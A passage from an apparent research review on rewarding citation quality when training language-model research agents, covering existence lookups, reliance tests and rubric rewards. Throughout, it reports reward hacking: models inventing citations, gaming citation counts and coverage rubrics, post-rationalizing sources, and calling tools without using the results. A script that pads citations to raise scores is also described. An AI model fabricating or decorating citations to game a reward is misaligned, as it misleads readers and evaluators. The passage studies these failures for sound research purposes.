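Failing a citation to a real work matters most in training. If a real but unindexed work gets the same score as an invented one, the reward encourages the policy to cite whatever the indexes cover best.

### Training on existence alone

Goyal used such a lookup to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model had no search tool and wrote its references from memory, so it wasn't a research agent. The project tested whether a reward could get a model to recall real papers more often. If an answer has *N* references, the reward is

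$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where *k* is the number of sentences without a citation and |*S*| is the number of sentences. An answer with no references gets −1. An invented reference costs twice as much as a real one earns, so more than two-thirds of the references must be real for a positive reward.

On a test question about irritable bowel syndrome, the untrained model gave eight references, two of which passed the lookup. Leaving aside the small penalty for uncited sentences, that answer scores (2 − 12)/8, or −1.25. After training, five of nine references passed, for a score of (5 − 8)/9, or −0.33.

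Goyal trained a model with GRPO on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of references that failed the lookup fell from 85.5% to 76.7% by step 750. The number of references per answer rose slightly from 7.2 to 7.7, so the model didn't improve its score by citing less. With further training, the failure rate rose to 79.7% at step 1,479. A smaller model also did best at step 750. The decline after that step is small enough to be noise, and Goyal offers several explanations without settling on one.

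Training improved the model only modestly. More than three-quarters of its references still failed, and an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better, at 68.5%. Goyal ran each training setup only once, so the size of the gain could also depend on chance.

After training, the share of the model's references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. The program rejected a reference if its DOI led to a different paper, but a reference without a DOI could still pass on its title. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from leaving out wrong DOIs rather than recalling more real papers. In the untrained model's answer about irritable bowel syndrome, four of the six rejected references failed because of their DOIs. References without DOIs are also harder for readers to look up, even though the reward was meant to produce references that people can find.

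After training, the model also cited famous papers more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* across the test answers rose from 68 to 89. This helped when a well-known paper fitted the question. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study of that effect, while the trained model cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward could not penalize this change because those papers exist.

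The reward formula also has a loophole that the model didn't exploit. Goyal scored answers without references at −1 so that the model couldn't avoid penalties by citing nothing. But an answer scores below −1 whenever fewer than a third of its references are real, and the trained model averaged −1.31 at its best, so it could have raised its reward by dropping all its references. It probably didn't because it almost never wrote an answer without references, and GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. A longer run or a different starting model might have exploited the loophole, so "harder to fool" applies to the lookup but not necessarily to the reward formula.

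### Choosing among retrieved papers

If a research agent can cite only what it has retrieved, it can't invent a source, so there is no need to reward it for citing sources that exist. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this restriction and rewards the agent for the harder task of finding the paper that a human author cited.

Each task is a sentence with a single citation, taken from a paper at one of five computer-science conferences, with the citation masked. The agent, built on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, gets the sentence and up to five actions. It can search Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, read a paper it has found, or select one, which ends the attempt. The software hides the paper the sentence came from, because its bibliography would give away the answer. The reward is 1 if the agent selects the cited paper and 0 otherwise. A program checks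 this without a judge model by comparing index identifiers, and falls back on titles when a paper has several versions.

After GRPO training on 350 sentences, accuracy on 299 sentences from 2025 papers rose from 49.4% to 59.8%, averaged over three test runs. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6%, and the agent picked it in 87.7% of those cases, up from 84.2%. Accuracy on 143 biomedical sentences also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%, without any biomedical training. Choi and colleagues also tried adding a bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in the results. With 350 training sentences the bonus lowered accuracy to 52.0%, and with 1,000 it made no clear difference.

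This is better evidence for a reward without a judge than Goyal's project, because the agent searches as a research agent would and the gain is large for so little training data. But the reward counts only the author's choice as correct. Choi and colleagues reviewed 100 of their sentences by hand and found another plausible source for 15 of them. An agent that chose that source would have earned nothing. The cited paper directly supported only 68 of the sentences. It gave background for another 20, and for most of the rest it gave partial support or was merely related. An agent can therefore earn the full reward for a citation that a support check would reject.

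The method also needs sentences whose citations somebody has already chosen. An agent writing a new report makes claims that no author has yet matched to a source, so the reward can train the agent to find sources but can't score the report. Choi and colleagues present their work as one stage of attribution and leave it to another stage to check whether the source supports the claim.

### Rewarding the look of a citation

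Counting citations is even easier than looking them up. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such a reward to see what would happen. They gave it yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for the number of citations and legal terms in its answer and for the answer's length. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right or whether the cited cases existed.

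The number of strings that looked like citations rose about tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, but we can infer little about citations from that. The reward for length pushed answers up to the 256-token limit, so most ended before the model gave the yes or no that was supposed to come last.

In an audit of 84 test answers, Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names and ran a structural check, which tests whether a citation has the right form. For a bare case name, each party's name needs at least three characters. All 12 passed. "Boxx v. Long" turned up five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Both look invented, but Sahoo and Shenk warn against calling any of the names fake before checking a case database. Their software kept only one word per party, so "States v. Scott" is probably a clipped form of *United States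 v. Scott*. They propose counting only citations found in a case-law database, though they didn't train a model that way.

Naboulsi asked whether ordinary training already has a similar effect. If the people or programs that rate answers score well-sourced ones higher without checking the sources, training could teach models to invent citations. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan in advance, then asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source.

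The first analysis covered twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three model families. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Naboulsi compared a plain question with one that also asked for at least two citations. The request raised the estimated share of answers with an invented citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in the further-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, or by 33.5 without a correction that Naboulsi made after finding that too many fakes had passed the database check. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

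Base models mostly stopped giving citations when asked for them, so their low figure doesn't show that they were careful. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and the difference over all fifteen was 41.5 points. One of the additions, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the further-trained models, inventing citations in 48% of its answers to plain questions and 72% when asked for sources. Part of the effect also arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one.

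The main prediction about training failed. Naboulsi expected further training to raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to remember the right reference but a made-up one would look convincing. If models invented references only because they couldn't remember the real ones, they should have behaved much the same on these questions as on those with no source at all. Fabrication on the obscure questions rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as much on questions with well-known sources. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve checkpoints. That chance rose to 83% with fifteen, where the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction. Most of the increase in fabrication had also appeared by the end of the first stage of further training, in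 which models imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

A separate experiment tested what a grader would reward if it didn't check whether citations were real. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and the publication venues looked. On pairs of answers from a model family it hadn't been trained on, it preferred the further-trained model's answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that rate fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The preference depended on the number of citations, and realistic-looking details added almost nothing.

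Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Models trained to follow instructions may instead be complying with requests for sources, even when they have none to give. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, which this study didn't do. Naboulsi, the only author, labeled all the hand-checked citations without a second labeler. The language model that helped classify citations also became stricter partway through the study. The tested models had no search tools, and none was a closed commercial model. The results give developers a good reason not to reward the number of citations without checking them, but they don't show that checking whether the citations exist would be enough.

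### Working links and unsupported claims

The main objection to an existence reward is that research agents already score well on existence and much worse on support. Onweller and colleagues gave their 14 agents research questions from a pool of 130 and checked each citation for a working link, a relevant page and factual support, using a judge model for the last two. The table shows the results for four of the commercial models.

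| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but more than half of its cited claims failed the support check. The true failure rate may be somewhat lower, because the judge had to fail any claim it was unsure about. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may not have meant it to cover. These choices are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

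Scores this high also give GRPO little training signal, because it learns only from score differences within a group of answers. If the only difference comes from one answer citing a journal that blocks automated requests, training makes that answer less likely, and the policy could learn to avoid such journals regardless of their quality.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine too many pages. Agents that have read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. They tested only two models this way, so it is unclear how steep the decline would be for others. At every setting, more than 92% of the links worked and more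 than 92% of the pages were relevant, so an existence reward would have given GPT-5.4 nearly the same score with 150 calls as with 2.

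## The case for rewarding evidence the agent relied on

Existence rewards and support rewards depend only on the finished answer and its sources, not on how the agent reached the answer. An agent can write a claim from memory, or guess it, and then search for a page that agrees. Because the link works and the page supports the claim, the agent receives both rewards in full, even though it would have written the same sentence without the page. The case for rewarding reliance is that training should reward evidence only when it affected what the agent wrote.

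Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that seems to fit. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer Berlin and cite a document that says so, whether it took the answer from the document or already knew it. A checker that reads only the claim and the source can't tell which happened. A test of reliance therefore has to change the evidence and see how the model responds, or require evidence that a lucky guess would lack.

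### Citations that follow a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, by changing the evidence it was given. They gave it five Wikipedia passages per question and took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", from a cited part of its answer. They then added the phrase to a different passage and asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had earlier judged that passage relevant but not cited it, and 12% of the time if the passage was random.

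Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four words from the model's answer in another passage. After subtracting the rate at which the model cited that passage without the added words, they found that 9% to 15% of citations moved to it on three sets of questions that used Wikipedia text, and 3% did on a fourth set that used other web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

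Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other groups had trained from this model with rewards for correct answers. None of the three did detectably better than the original model, and one, R-Search, did 3 points worse on the web text. The samples were large enough to detect a difference of about 7 points. Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages instead of letting the agents search, so the agents might behave differently in normal use. Still, Huang and colleagues also found, when they removed their citation rewards, that training for correct answers doesn't teach a model to cite well.

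These experiments are weaker evidence for a reliance reward than they first appear. A cartoon summary with four stray words at the end doesn't support the claim about Ledger, so a strict support check would reject the new citation too. The tests show that models sometimes cite by matching words, but not how often they cite a supporting passage they didn't rely on. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading, that the model may have been following their instruction to answer only from the passages, since the passage it cited did contain the planted words. They haven't checked by hand how often each reading applies.

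They propose using the same trick in training and penalizing the agent whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would need no judge model, but nobody has yet reported training an agent that way.

### Requiring evidence for every step

An agent can also reach the right answer after checking little of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give an example from their training data in *Chaining the Evidence*. The question's clues lead from a charity that raises money for three health organizations to a city known for its stone buildings, then to a bus station, a highway and finally a scenic road beside a river. The question asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on correct answers worked from the last few clues. It found the road and the right body, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, and cited Wikipedia for both. It never identified the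 city as Kingston, Ontario, and guessed in its notes that it might be Ottawa or St. Paul.

Zhang and colleagues designed Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) to discourage such shortcuts. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, using placeholders for the names the question hides. E0 always stands for the final answer. One fact might be that E4 is a bus station on a boulevard named after E5. The facts stay fixed throughout training. Scoring each answer then takes three steps.

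First, a judge model looks for the name that the agent's final response gives to each placeholder. A fact moves to the next step only if the response gives a name for every placeholder in it. The names don't have to match the ones used to write the question.

Second, software gathers the text the agent saw from the pages it cited, up to 20 pages to discourage citing in bulk. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each fact with the names filled in. In a small manual review, a human agreed with 95% of these verdicts.

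Third, software links facts that share a name and keeps only those that connect to the answer, directly or through other supported facts. Without this step, an agent could earn credit for finding any bus station that fits the description. The CaRR score is the number of facts kept divided by the number in the question. For example, if a question has ten facts, the response names everything in eight, the cited pages support six of those, and one of the six connects to nothing else, then five facts remain and the score is 0.5.

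A modified version of GRPO, called C-GRPO, adds this score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

Here $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{R}_r$ is the CaRR score divided by the highest score in the group. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.3, so a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing however good its citations are. When every answer in a group is correct, C-GRPO can still favor the one with the most complete evidence, which an outcome-only reward can't do.

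They trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 such questions. Both models first learned to imitate sample runs, then went through reinforcement learning with a limit of 64,000 tokens per run. The tests used limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks of hard search questions, calculated from the separate scores.

| Training | 4B, 64k tokens | 4B, 128k tokens | 30B, 64k tokens | 30B, 128k tokens |
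|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Then reward for correct answers | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Then C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, the outcome-only models did slightly worse than the models trained only by imitation. The outcome-only models had apparently learned to finish quickly rather than use the extra room. The number of tool calls supports this, because it kept falling under outcome-only training but rose under C-GRPO after an initial dip.

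Restricting the bonus to correct answers was essential. When Zhang and colleagues also gave it to wrong answers, the 4B model's average at the longer limit fell from 36.6 to 27.1, below where it had started. In groups with few correct answers, a wrong answer with good citations could score above average, and training then reinforced it. Leaving out the third step, which checks that facts connect to the answer, lowered the average to 31.9.

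These figures all measure whether the agent found the right answer. To assess citations, Zhang and colleagues counted the facts in each question that an agent had supported and connected to the answer, using a set of BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had solved. The C-GRPO agent averaged 5.2 of about ten facts per question, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-only agent and 4.5 after imitation alone. Even with a reward for complete evidence, the agent left about half of the facts without a documented link to the answer.

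CaRR doesn't test reliance, since it never removes a page to see whether the answer changes. An agent that guesses the answer and then finds a page for every link earns the full bonus. CaRR also pools the text of all the cited pages, so a citation placed beside the wrong sentence isn't penalized. But adding citations the agent didn't rely on still takes a lot of work, because an agent that has found a page for each link has done most of the research the question called for, even if it guessed the answer first.

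### Swapping the evidence

*PoU* (Proof-of-Use; Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learn to call search tools without using what the tools return, a behavior it calls tool-call hacking. The paper identifies two symptoms: an agent calls one tool almost exclusively, or its reasoning doesn't depend on the results.

Their evidence for the first symptom comes from DeepResearcher, an open agent with web search and a browser. They retrained it with a third tool, a database of linked facts known as a knowledge graph. Web search then made up 94.6% of its calls. An agent trained with Proof-of-Use made 51.8% of its calls to web search, 27.5% to the knowledge graph and 20.7% to the browser. Heavy use of one tool may be inefficient, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored what the tool returned.

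Proof-of-Use requires the agent to begin each reasoning step after a tool call by stating, yes or no, whether the results were helpful. The agent then lists the identifiers of the results it will use, or leaves the list empty if it answered no. The total reward is the average of three parts.

The first part is a format check, which scores a step +1 if the verdict has the right form, agrees with the list, and cites only identifiers that exist, and −1 otherwise. The run's score is the average over its steps.

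The second part tests the verdict by altering the evidence. Let *q* be the probability the model assigns to "yes" given the real results, and *q*′ the probability after the change. If the verdict was yes, software replaces the cited results with unrelated text, and the reward is *q* − *q*′. If the verdict was no, software replaces one result with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, and the reward is *q*′ − *q*. An agent whose probability of "yes" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when the evidence becomes irrelevant earns 0.7. Each alteration requires running the model again, so Ma and colleagues normally test one step per run.

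The third part scores the final answer by averaging two numbers. The first is a judge model's rating, 0, 0.5 or 1, of whether the answer follows from everything the agent cited. The second is an F1 score for how closely the answer matches the reference. If the judge gives a 1 and the F1 score is 0.8, this part is 0.9. With a perfect format score and the 0.7 from above, the total is (1 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3, or 0.87.

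The weakness of this design is that the swap tests only the agent's verdict on a passage, not its answer. An agent could earn the full reward by learning to tell relevant text from irrelevant text, and still answer from memory. The judge's rating doesn't detect this, because it measures support rather than reliance. The inserted passage may also be false, so after a "no" verdict the reward favors a model that calls a convincing falsehood helpful.

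On seven question-answering benchmarks, a judge model marked 67.0% of Proof-of-Use's answers correct on average, compared with 61.8% for the original DeepResearcher. The Proof-of-Use agent also had the knowledge graph and had first imitated sample runs by GPT-5, so the reward wasn't the only difference. On two biomedical benchmarks with a search tool that was new to the agents, Proof-of-Use scored 45.6 and 48.7, while the three-tool version of DeepResearcher scored 37.1 and 42.4.

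None of these scores measures reliance. The most direct evidence about it comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then carried on, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say full runs show the same pattern, but they give only one example and no rates.

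### Removing the cited text

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) measures reliance more directly, using the model's own probabilities instead of a judge. The model receives a question and a long text *C*, divided into numbered sentences. It writes a statement *r* and cites a set of sentences *E* from the text. *SelfCite* then calculates the probability the model assigns to *r* when *E* is removed from *C* and when only *E* is kept.

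If the citation is necessary, removing the cited sentences should make the statement less likely:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

If it is sufficient, the cited sentences alone should keep the statement likely:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is the sum of the two. The term for the full text cancels, which leaves

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

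Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −10 with the full text, −25 without the cited sentences and −12 with only those sentences. The drop is 15 and the hold is −2, so the reward is their sum, 13. If the citation instead pointed to an irrelevant sentence, the log-probability might stay at −10 without that sentence and fall to −25 with only that sentence, giving a reward of −15.

Chuang and colleagues applied this to an eight-billion-parameter model that could already cite. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward, without changing the statement's wording. They then trained the model on about 2,000 documents to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones. GPT-4o scored the results on five sets of long-document tasks. The average citation F1 score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, to 77.9 with training alone, and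 to 79.1 with both. The answers were about as correct as before.

The training had to control for citation length, because the chosen citations tended to be slightly longer than the rejected originals. A model trained on them directly learned to cite more text instead of better text, and its F1 score on one of the five sets fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues then added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they matched the chosen ones in length, and the score rose to 71.5.

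GPT-4o judged support, while the reward measured only reliance. Choosing the text that the model relied on therefore produced better-supported citations, and the preference training needed no support labels. This is good evidence that the reward is useful, though perhaps more as an easier substitute for a support check than as a guard against decorative citations. Because the method changes only the citation, it can't stop a model from answering from memory. If the model can already state from memory that Berlin is the capital, removing the cited sentence hardly lowers the probability of the statement, and the method picks the best citation available.

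SelfCite worked with documents supplied in advance, and a research agent would complicate the measurement. If three pages give the same date, removing one leaves the date in the other two, so the drop in the claim's probability is close to zero even though the citation is good. The agent may also have copied the date into its notes, so software would have to remove the notes as well as the page.

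### Reliance without support, and support without reliance

A model can rely heavily on a page and still misread it. In most of the citation errors that Huang and colleagues read by hand, the model had misread the passage it cited. If a page says that a bridge opened in 1954 and the model writes that construction began that year, removing the page will make the false sentence much less likely, so SelfCite's formula gives the citation a high reward. A reliance reward alone can therefore reinforce misreadings, which is one reason Wallat and colleagues include support in their definition of a faithful citation.

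The opposite case, where a source supports a claim but isn't where the claim came from, is harder to settle. A doctor who has known the standard dose of a drug for years will still cite a reference for it so that readers can check. Few people would call that citation dishonest, and it meets the standard of Rashkin and colleagues. But Wallat and colleagues argue that a language model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation, because a citation should show where the information came from. If an agent followed that rule, its readers would lose sources they could have used to check many true claims.

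Wallat and colleagues' argument is stronger where readers can't easily check the sources. They have law and medicine in mind, where the documents are difficult and a reader may trust a claim mainly because it appears to come from one. An agent that starts with a conclusion and looks only for pages that agree can also write a one-sided report in which every sentence has support. Nakano and colleagues had a similar concern about WebGPT. Removing the cited pages could expose the problem, because the agent would still reach the same conclusion.

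For most reports, though, a reader who opens the cited page mainly needs to know whether it supports the sentence. It seems reasonable to require that the source support the claim, and to treat whether the agent relied on it as extra information about how far to trust the agent's account of its research. A reward that penalized every supported claim the agent could have made without the source would train it to hide useful sources or understate what it can answer without them.

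### Questions without a known structure

CaRR can demand a complete chain of evidence because each question is built around one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions, where some requirements go unstated. A request for a report on whether a city should build a tram has no hidden names to recover and no single answer for the facts to connect to. Chains may still be a good model for claims that combine several sources, but a judge would have to work out each chain from the report itself, with no reference chain to compare it to.

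Zhang and colleagues suggest training agents on puzzles and relying on the habits to carry over to report writing. They had their agents write reports for DeepResearch Bench, a set of PhD-level research tasks. The 30B model scored 42.0 after C-GRPO, compared with 39.3 after outcome-only training and 37.5 after imitation. The scores covered comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, but not citation accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether an agent that learns to document every link in a puzzle also cites more carefully in a report.

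## The case against a separate citation reward

The case against a separate citation reward is that developers can get good citations without one. They can use a rubric that grades the whole answer, examples for the model to imitate, or software that restricts and repairs citations outside training. A separate reward also gives the policy another score to exploit. The policy can raise a reward for supported claims by deleting a useful claim that is hard to source, and Goyal's model, trained to cite papers that exist, began citing famous papers that were less relevant to the question. The checks also take time and money.

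Imitation has the strongest record. It produced the largest gain in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and Zhu and colleagues' agent cited well after imitating only 200 examples. A checker can also help choose the examples. After training DR Tulu by imitation, Shao and colleagues sampled two to four of its answers per question, kept those that scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision, and trained the model on them. This helped slightly at first, but after reinforcement learning the model did worse on two benchmarks than one that had skipped the extra round. Good examples can teach a model to cite, but it may not keep citing if it is then trained on a different reward, so the case against a separate citation reward depends largely on what a rubric can do.

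### Training with and without the reward

Shao and colleagues tested whether DR Tulu still needed its citation reward after 650 steps of reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of the model from that point to step 1,300 with the same settings, except that only one kept the citation reward.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
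| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

They conclude that DR Tulu's gains come from the rubric, not the citation reward. That is fair for overall quality, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about citations. Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the experiment compares keeping the reward with stopping it. A model that never had the reward might cite much worse. There was also only one run of each kind, and the gap of 0.6 is about as large as the 0.5 difference that Shao and colleagues got by giving the finished agent different browser software.

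The paper doesn't report citation scores for the two runs. The ScholarQA-CS2 score averages four measures, including citation precision and recall. If both had fallen by four points without the reward, the two content measures would have had to rise by more than four points each to hide it. A large drop in citation quality within 650 steps is therefore unlikely. But the main run went much longer without the reward, and its citations did get worse.

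Another of their experiments suggests that a separate citation reward does help. They trained a model for 500 steps with one general rubric for every question, which asked for comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence but didn't mention citations. Scores fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points on HealthBench, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, but rose from 73.4 to 80.6 on ScholarQA-CS2, the only one of the four with separate citation scores. The citation reward was on until step 650 in such runs, so it is the most likely cause of the rise. The training questions were all scientific, but that probably doesn't explain it, because ResearchQA also has scholarly questions and its score fell.

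### Criteria written during training

A fixed rubric can't cover every way a policy will find to exploit it. DR Tulu addresses this by adding new criteria during training, which Shao and colleagues call evolving rubrics. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. At each training step, the policy writes eight answers to the question. GPT-4.1 then reads all eight, along with the searches behind them and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new ones. Positive criteria describe a strength that only some answers have, such as a finding that one search turned up, and negative criteria describe a fault.

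A judge model scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. If *j*ₖ is the score on criterion *k* and *w*ₖ its weight, the rubric reward is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Suppose two positive criteria have a weight of 1 each. An answer that fully meets one and half meets the other gets a reward of 1.5/2, or 0.75. If a negative criterion with a weight of −1 also applies in full, the reward drops to 0.25. Software then discards any new criterion on which all eight answers scored the same, and keeps the five criteria whose scores vary most. Without the evolving criteria, the average over three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower.

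Shao and colleagues say a negative criterion can catch tricks such as verbatim copying from sources, but they don't show this happening. They do show a different trick being suppressed. They trained a model on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (answering with the help of retrieved documents), and started with one criterion, that the survey mention the first paper on the method. Some answers came back as Python code. GPT-4.1 wrote criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than in a run with the original criterion alone. The model had no search tool in this test, so it had no sources to copy or miscite.

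The method may work less well on citations, for two reasons. First, the judge that applies the criteria sees the question and the answer, but not the retrieved text. It can notice Python code, but it would have to recognize copied sentences without seeing the original, and it can't tell whether a snippet supports a claim unless the criterion happens to state the fact. Second, GPT-4.1 is instructed to write only criteria that separate the answers it is given, so if all eight share a flaw, no criterion against it should appear.

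### Restricting and repairing citations

Software can rule out invented sources without any reward. DR Tulu relies on its prompt, which tells the model to cite only identifiers that its tools returned. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how the presentation of search results affects which ones agents cite, adds a check. If an answer contains no valid source identifier, the software prompts the model once to correct it while keeping the substance and using only sources already found. The GPT models never needed this correction in the main runs, but Grok needed it for 121 of 219 answers. A model that adds sources at this stage is choosing them for claims it has already written, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

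Other tools deliberately search for evidence after the text is written. RARR (2022) wrote questions about a finished text, searched for evidence, and edited statements that the evidence contradicted while changing as little else as possible. The repair agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) works similarly on research reports. It picks out the claims that the conclusions depend on and retrieves new evidence for each. It keeps claims that the evidence supports, corrects those that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

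*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and then audits the citations with an entailment classifier. The auditor removes invalid addresses. For each factual sentence without a source, it finds the most similar passages and attaches one only if the classifier is confident that the passage supports the sentence. It also drops a source that adds little if the remaining ones still support the sentence. This last step is similar to ALCE's precision test, except that the software corrects the citation instead of scoring it. The classifier matters because Gao and colleagues got poor citations when they attached the closest passage without such a test.

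*Camyla* (2026), a system that carries out research on medical image segmentation and writes it up, leaves placeholders for citations in its drafts. A citation agent reads 200 characters of context around each one, searches Semantic Scholar, and has a language model compare the best match with that context. Across 40 manuscripts, it inserted a median of 24 references per manuscript, and a manual check found that fewer than 5% were only loosely related to the claim. But the language model is given only the title and abstract, so it can more easily confirm that a paper is on the right subject than that it supports a particular number. The narrower *citecheck* (2026) verifies and repairs the bibliographic details of a manuscript's references.

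Developers can still be tempted to optimize for a scorer when they handle citations outside training. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes another system for writing fact-checking articles. Its clean-up program repairs broken citation brackets and replaces file names with web addresses, which is harmless. If the article mentions a source file without citing it, the program also adds the file to the citations so that it counts towards recall, without tying it to any claim. The paper states that the program is meant to improve the automatic scores and doesn't check whether sources support the claims. This is still better in one respect than a policy that has learned to do the same thing, since anyone can read the rule and delete it.

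Asking the agent to repair its own report is riskier. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports by Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had no citations left after the agent reflected on its draft and revised it. Even when the request concerned only format, 21% of its revised reports had no cited URLs. OpenAI's Deep Research lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations in revision. A tool that edits citations separately from the prose avoids this failure.

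### What a coverage rubric rewards

The main reply to this position is that a rubric can be gamed too. Most rubrics list things a good answer should contain, and the reward is the weighted share of the list that the answer covers, so adding a sentence may earn another point and rarely loses one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this incentive on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. After a four-billion-parameter model was trained on such a reward, its coverage of the rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever," it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'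 criteria for that prompt, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

Adding up independent points is part of the problem. When the reward gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them, the physicians' score recovered to 34.9 with no change in the criteria's wording. The paper's full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions that void it, reached 36.8. Both scores are still far below the untrained model's. A language model assigned all of these scores, so they are estimates of what physicians would think.

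### Adding precision to the rubric

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat rubric coverage as recall and add the missing precision. Their reward, FORK, divides an answer into sentences and asks whether each is both necessary and correct. To decide necessity, a grader model matches every criterion the answer meets to the sentences that meet it. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which those sentences share equally. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary. If *Nᵢ* is 1 for a necessary sentence, *Cᵢ* is 1 for a correct one, and both are otherwise 0, the precision of an answer with *n* sentences is

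$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

The reward combines *P* with coverage *R*:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

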